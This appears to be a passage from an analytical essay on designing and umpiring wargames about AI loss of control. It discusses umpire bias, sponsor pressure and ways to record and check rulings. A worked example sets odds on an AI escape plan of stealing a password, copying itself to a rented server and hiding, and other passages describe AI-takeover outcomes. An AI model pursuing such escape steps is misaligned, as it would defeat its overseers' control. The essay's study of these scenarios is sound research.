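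The evidence for such drift is thin. The coup in The Endgame may look like drift because the game had no formal winner, but the players behind it also had no regular decisions to make. Players of the AI Futures exercise have kept going for five or six hours with nothing to win. Many of them work on AI or national security, though, so they have their own reasons to take the future seriously.

Removing the prize also leaves room for other artificial motives. War on the Rocks notes that wargames, unlike real life, give players a strong bias towards action. People who have given up an afternoon want something to happen, and a player whose president wisely does very little for four rounds may feel the time was wasted. Others will steer towards a happy ending because they want AI to turn out safe, as China's player expected the rest of the group to do. The designer can see and change a scoring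 rule, but these motives differ between groups and nobody writes them down.

In RAND's format, a group has to agree on advice and has no opponent, so it can't drift far in two hours and nobody gains by tricking anyone. Smith and colleagues could therefore treat disagreements in Robot Insurgency as differences of judgement about the crisis. But a cabinet that only advises never has to choose between its country's interests and the world's while a rival makes the same choice, and that choice is central to an AI race.

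In a game with rival teams and no winner, players could write their own aims. Before the first round, each would note the best outcome their character could realistically hope for and the worst the character would accept rather than risk a catastrophe. The umpire would collect the notes and read them out at the end, and the group would discuss who had kept to them. Players would then have something to work towards without competing for a single prize. An American player who had written "China leads, but we still govern ourselves" might also have remembered that limit when Chinese cyber power began to grow.

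## How far do designers and umpires determine the outcome, and what limits them?

Players who write down their aims before a game can check afterwards whether they kept to them. Few organisers examine the umpire's choices in the same way, although these may matter more. Stephen Downes-Martin of the US Naval War College argues in *Adjudication* (2013) that umpires are the dominant players in a game, though people mistake them for impartial controllers. He thinks this mistake, and the habit of treating players' decisions as a game's main result, make games unreliable when they deal with new problems on which there is little experience or data. His argument applies to games about the escape of an AI system, which is a problem of this kind.

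### Before, during and after play

*Wargame Pathologies*, by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, divides a wargame into ten parts, from the objectives and the scenario to the analysis and the audience. Umpires belong to only one of the ten, so a designer can decide a lot before an umpire rules on anything.

In the online game in which Alphabet broke the treaty, China's player cited the country's one-point starting lead in cyber power as a reason to build up cyber power instead of AI. If the designers had given the Americans that lead, the player might have kept to the original plan, and the Americans might have had no Chinese cyber lead to fear.

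The wording of a player's instructions can matter even more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute. In two versions, the models set their own aims and avoided war, even after the designers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, the designers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to know why the result changed. Human players might respond differently, but a designer who writes "your aim is to win the AI race" on a role card should expect that line to affect the ending.

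The questions that staff bring to a game also affect what they find. Smith and colleagues wanted to find out what the government lacked, so almost any group of players would have given them a list of things to build. The list is useful for planning, but its length is weak evidence of how badly prepared the government is. The facilitator could assess preparedness more fairly by also asking which existing powers the players would use and which items on their list they could do without.

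After a game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitators decide what happened, using a form on which they recount the main events and rank how strongly eleven themes featured, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report similar themes among the recurring storylines. These themes may well be common, but people also remember more easily what a form has asked them about.

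### A word in private

The private call in the Alphabet game shows how much an umpire's hint can contribute to a player's decision. A leader planning an attack has to guess whether it will succeed and how the rest of the world will react. The game master answered the second question by telling China's player that other countries would condone a military attack.

The attack left Alphabet with one point of talent for its attempt at AGI, and the attempt failed. If China had used only the anonymous cyberattacks its player had been considering, Alphabet might have kept enough researchers to build AGI, and the game's outcome would then have depended on whether that AGI was safe.

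The American team got no comparable help in responding to Alphabet's breach. Telling the team that the government could try to seize the company would have been just as reasonable as the remark to China, and it might have led to a different ending. An umpire who helps whoever asks tends to favour players who know what to ask, and China's player had played before.

The game master's published summary of the game doesn't mention the call. Outsiders know about it only because China's player described it. Without a record of the call, nobody can tell whether that player remembered the wording accurately, or whether the game master meant it as advice or as a forecast of world opinion.

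### How rulings compound

Modest disagreements between umpires about each step of a plan can produce very different games. In this invented example, an AI's escape plan succeeds only if it steals a password, copies itself to a rented server, and then stays hidden there for a month. One umpire gives each step a 30 per cent chance, another 45 per cent, and a third 60 per cent. The last column assumes that the AI can start the whole plan again in each of six rounds.

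| Umpire's odds for each step | Chance that one plan succeeds | Chance of at least one success in six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% | 15% |
| 45% | 9.1% | 44% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 77% |

The most generous umpire gives each of the plan's three steps twice the probability that the strictest does, so the whole plan is eight times as likely to succeed. Over six rounds, the AI will probably escape under the generous umpire and probably fail under the strict one. Both umpires might sincerely defend their numbers, since nobody has good data on any of the steps.

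The umpire also chooses how many steps to divide a plan into. Treating the escape as a single action with a 60 per cent chance makes it almost three times as likely to succeed as splitting it into three actions at 60 per cent each. Players who describe their plans in detail can therefore reduce their own chances, because the umpire sees more places where something could go wrong.

An umpire's errors are more likely to share a direction than to be random, so fewer will cancel out over a long session. For example, an umpire who thinks advanced AI would be very hard to contain will probably favour the AI in rulings on passwords, servers and hiding.

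### Two cautious governments

In Kwa's two sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the humans won easily when the US government was the cautious power, and the AIs won easily when China was. Kwa's explanation is that China had less leverage because its prospects were worse if talks failed. Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race while accepting some risk that AI takes over, so China gains from almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes a pause, it has little to offer a leading country that isn't worried about a takeover, even if China is ahead on safety and puts all its resources into catching up on computing power.

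The argument is convincing, but much of it was built into the set-up, including the American lead in computing power and the late start. The designers also wanted the other roles played realistically, which in the session with the cautious China meant American leaders who cared little about a takeover. The session showed what probably follows from those assumptions, but it is not evidence that American leaders would be so careless.

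Two sessions also can't show that the choice of cautious country caused the results. The AI's goals came from a random draw, and milder goals would have made the humans' task easier. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, so another player in that role might have done better. Kwa had also learned from the first session before playing the second. Even if the choice of cautious country made no difference and humans won half of all sessions, chance would produce this pair of results a quarter of the time.

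Five sessions of each kind would be much more informative. If the cautious country made no difference, the humans would win all five of one kind and none of the other only about once in 500 times. But ten five-hour sessions with a dozen players each would take 600 player-hours. RAND could run its two-hour exercise about 22 times in that many player-hours, judging by the 1,400 that Girven reports for 52 runs.

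### The same three people

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about their own position in their study of lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and then wrote the study. They are of the same gender and similar in age and academic background, and they recruited new facilitators through their professional networks. They also exchanged lessons throughout, so a pattern reported by all three doesn't count as three separate observations.

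Their players were also similar. They tended to be young, educated and fairly affluent people from Europe and North America, and half of the 43 games took place in Britain. All five conference games were at events of the effective altruism community, whose members often know and worry a lot about AI risk.

The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts. They wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be faster than the players had assumed, and a shorter story kept world politics familiar. The designers later found the accelerated pace closer to reality than they had expected. The faster pace was reasonable for a teaching game, but it makes the game poor evidence that governments can't keep up with AI.

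Running the game also made the facilitators more worried that a race could cause a war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected Western countries' independence. One reason was that players acting as the Chinese government tended to take AI safety seriously. But most players were Westerners, and the facilitators noticed that many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones, so the evidence about China came largely from Western players' imagination. If designers build such a lesson into the next version of a game, later players will seem to confirm it.

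The study did include some protection against this. A co-author who had not run any of the games led the review. Each facilitator answered the questions alone, with notes only from their own sessions, before the three compared answers. The researchers also hope other teams will design and run similar games, so that people can compare the results.

### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

A director with sound judgement may still lose control of the game. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes pressure from the director's superiors, the senior people who lead the player teams, and the sponsor who commissioned the game. All of them can demand changes, and few are experts in game design.

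He once watched the sponsor's representative and a senior leader from the director's own organisation overrule the director and change a major game halfway through. The sponsor lost information it needed, and analysts could no longer compare what happened before and after the change. In another game, a retired three-star officer who led a team redesigned it during play, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had commissioned it.

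Some sponsors want the game to support an answer they already have. Others leave the planning to staff who misunderstand what the sponsor wants. When staff described one sponsor's main objective, Downes-Martin refused to proceed until he had met the sponsor, who flatly contradicted their description.

He also applies research on scientific fraud. In nearly all cases, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to repeat an experiment exactly. He thinks all three may apply to the people behind any important national-security game. They could easily apply to loss-of-control games, since many designers have firm opinions about AI risk and no two sessions are alike. This is a reason to want checks that don't depend on the designer's good faith, though it doesn't show that anyone has cheated.

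His main remedy is an interview of about an hour with the sponsor in person. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why they want it, why they don't already have it, and when they will leave their post. The director then writes a paper of one to three pages for the sponsor to sign. Suppose an AI company commissions a game about an escaped model. By asking why the company doesn't already have what it wants, the director might learn that its security team has twice requested money for a shutdown plan and been refused. The director would then know that someone at the company may be hoping for a frightening session.

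If superiors insist on changes during a game, Downes-Martin says the director should warn them of the likely damage and record in the report who ordered the changes and what effect they had. He also recommends recruiting senior players early enough to use their good ideas in the design, and asking them to commit to playing the game as designed. This takes time, and the director may have to turn away a famous guest.

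It also helps if the sponsor doesn't control the money. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI starts its own projects and pays for them partly with gifts, and RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Several funders that Smith and colleagues name, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, are well known for supporting work on AI risk. Even if they never comment on a scenario, their funding helps determine which scenarios get written. Intelligence Rising's facilitators received a fixed rate for paid sessions, so their fee didn't depend on how the game ended, although a pleased client may be more likely to recommend the game.

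### Binding the umpire before play

Publishing the rules and odds lets outsiders challenge them. After the Alphabet game, a reader asked for the full rules and said that without them there was almost nothing useful to comment on. The organisers had shared introductory slides, but many rules were still in development and only the developers knew them. Outsiders could learn that the American offer to submit to China had failed, but not what odds the game master had given it.

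Designers who publish their rules must finish them and keep them up to date, and people who study the rules gain an advantage over newcomers. Designers can avoid most of these problems by showing the complete rules to a few outside critics before the game and publishing the odds afterwards.

An umpire who sets odds before play can't change them later to help a favourite or liven up a dull game. But preparing odds takes work, and players will always do something the umpire didn't prepare for, as Alphabet did. A general rule, such as rolling once for each plan however many steps it has, can cover some of these surprises. If one umpire tends to say 30 per cent and another 60, their odds for a three-step plan will then differ by a factor of two, instead of the factor of eight they would get by rolling for each step. The drawback is that a complicated plan is harder to judge as a whole than in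 parts.

Umpires sometimes need to overrule a printed number that gives an absurd result. Designers should specify in the rules when umpires may do this, because players who see an unexplained change will stop trusting the other numbers, and staff will have trouble comparing that session with others.

Outside technical judges can supply odds that neither the designer nor the players are qualified to estimate. But many people with the right skills work for AI companies and may be reluctant to say that their employer's monitoring would fail. An organiser could get odds from two judges with different employers, use each set in a separate session, and tell the players afterwards how much the odds differed.

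### Checking rulings during play

Several umpires can correct one another's mistakes, but only if they have different views. Umpires who all learned the subject from the same colleagues may make the same mistake, with more confidence. A useful pair might be a researcher who expects AI to improve very quickly and a network engineer who doubts it. They need to agree on how to combine their estimates, because the method affects the result. If the umpires in the escape example average their estimates for each step, the plan has a 9.1 per cent chance of success. If they each estimate the chance for the whole plan and average the results, it has about a 12 per cent chance. A second umpire also has to be paid and slows down every ruling.

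Players can also act as a check through open adjudication, in which they defend their own actions and discuss the results together. CSIAC warns that this takes up everyone's time, not just the referee's. Organisers could limit each team to two challenges per game and hear the rest in the debrief.

Rank can distort challenges. A former general may win an argument about computer networks because nobody wants to contradict him, so players could submit written objections anonymously.

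### Records and replays

A log makes it possible to question rulings afterwards, but busy people don't always keep one. Intelligence Rising's facilitators completed their form for only 17 of the 43 games. RAND assigns dedicated note-takers, which requires at least one more person per session.

The log should include umpires' advice as well as their rulings. When a player asks privately whether the world would accept an attack, the umpire could record the question and answer, then give the same kind of help to any team that later asks something similar. Umpires will probably also advise more carefully if they expect everyone to read the advice later.

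Staff can check their summary of what players said by sending them a draft and asking for corrections. The summary should list disagreements that remained at the end, or players who disagreed with the majority may reasonably suspect that the organisers only wanted their endorsement. Four people wrote accounts of the Alphabet game, and only one account includes the private call.

Replaying a game with one assumption changed is the most direct way to find out how the designer's choice affected the outcome. For the Alphabet game, the group could return to the moment before the private call, and this time the game master would say that allies would punish a military attack with sanctions. If China attacked anyway, the original remark probably mattered less than it seems. The replay would take perhaps half an hour, but the players would already know Alphabet's secret and how the attack turned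 out. A new group wouldn't know either, but its members would differ from the original players in many other ways.

Language models can help a designer choose what to compare, but they can't replace the people in such a comparison. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with the same model and scenario, varying whether the players set their own goals and whether they choose moves from a menu. A designer could test a dozen features of a loss-of-control game this way, then test only the two or three that made the most difference with people.

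### Fifty-two runs

RAND relies mainly on repetition. Girven counted 52 runs, almost six per scenario, which is enough to show that a reaction isn't peculiar to one guest. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

Agreement between a few groups can easily arise by chance. If only half of all possible groups would favour a measure, four groups chosen at random would all favour it one time in 16. Across 32 such measures, about two would therefore get unanimous support by chance. This would be rare with ten groups, the number that played the pandemic scenario described by Shenk and colleagues. Smith and colleagues say they will wait until a scenario has been run enough times before looking for trends or judging which policies are best.

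More runs don't correct an error that is in every run. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. RAND's groups had different members but read much the same script, and the same team analysed the notes. The groups also weren't a random sample of officials. RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy or national security, then added people whom the invitees or its own AI experts recommended, and officials who had shown an interest in AI. People who find the subject far-fetched were probably less likely to come. RAND could learn more about its own influence by asking another institution, perhaps one that doubts the danger, to write its own version of the same crisis.

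### In defence of a strong umpire

An organiser who adopted every safeguard would have a slow game and an umpire who was afraid to rule. There is a good case for giving an experienced umpire real power, because nobody has a tested model of how an AI escapes or how a cabinet would respond. Fixed rules also depend on human judgement, in this case the designer's, made months earlier without knowing what the players would do.

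Wargamers at the Naval War College write in War on the Rocks that technology can help their games, but that more of it doesn't necessarily make the analysis more rigorous. CSIAC likewise expects that wargames meant for discovery will still need human umpires, aided by better tools.

In the Alphabet game, for example, the game master judged that the American team's offer to submit to Chinese rule was very unlikely to succeed. If a formula had converted diplomatic influence into a chance of success, the offer might have succeeded, and the players would have spent the rest of the game in a world that few of them could take seriously. Good umpires correct implausible results like this all the time, and players may not notice.

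This justifies letting the umpire make rulings, but not giving private hints or using odds that nobody wrote down, since an umpire can rule firmly and still keep a record. How much freedom the umpire should have also depends on what people will do with the result. In a class on AI policy, a facilitator with strong opinions does little harm if the students hear those opinions at the start. If ministers will cite the ending to justify spending, the organisers should at least have run the game with a second umpire who disagrees with the first.

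Even an umpire working alone can help the players judge the result. At the start of the debrief, the umpire can name the ruling they felt least sure about and ask the group to work out how the game would have ended if that ruling had gone the other way.
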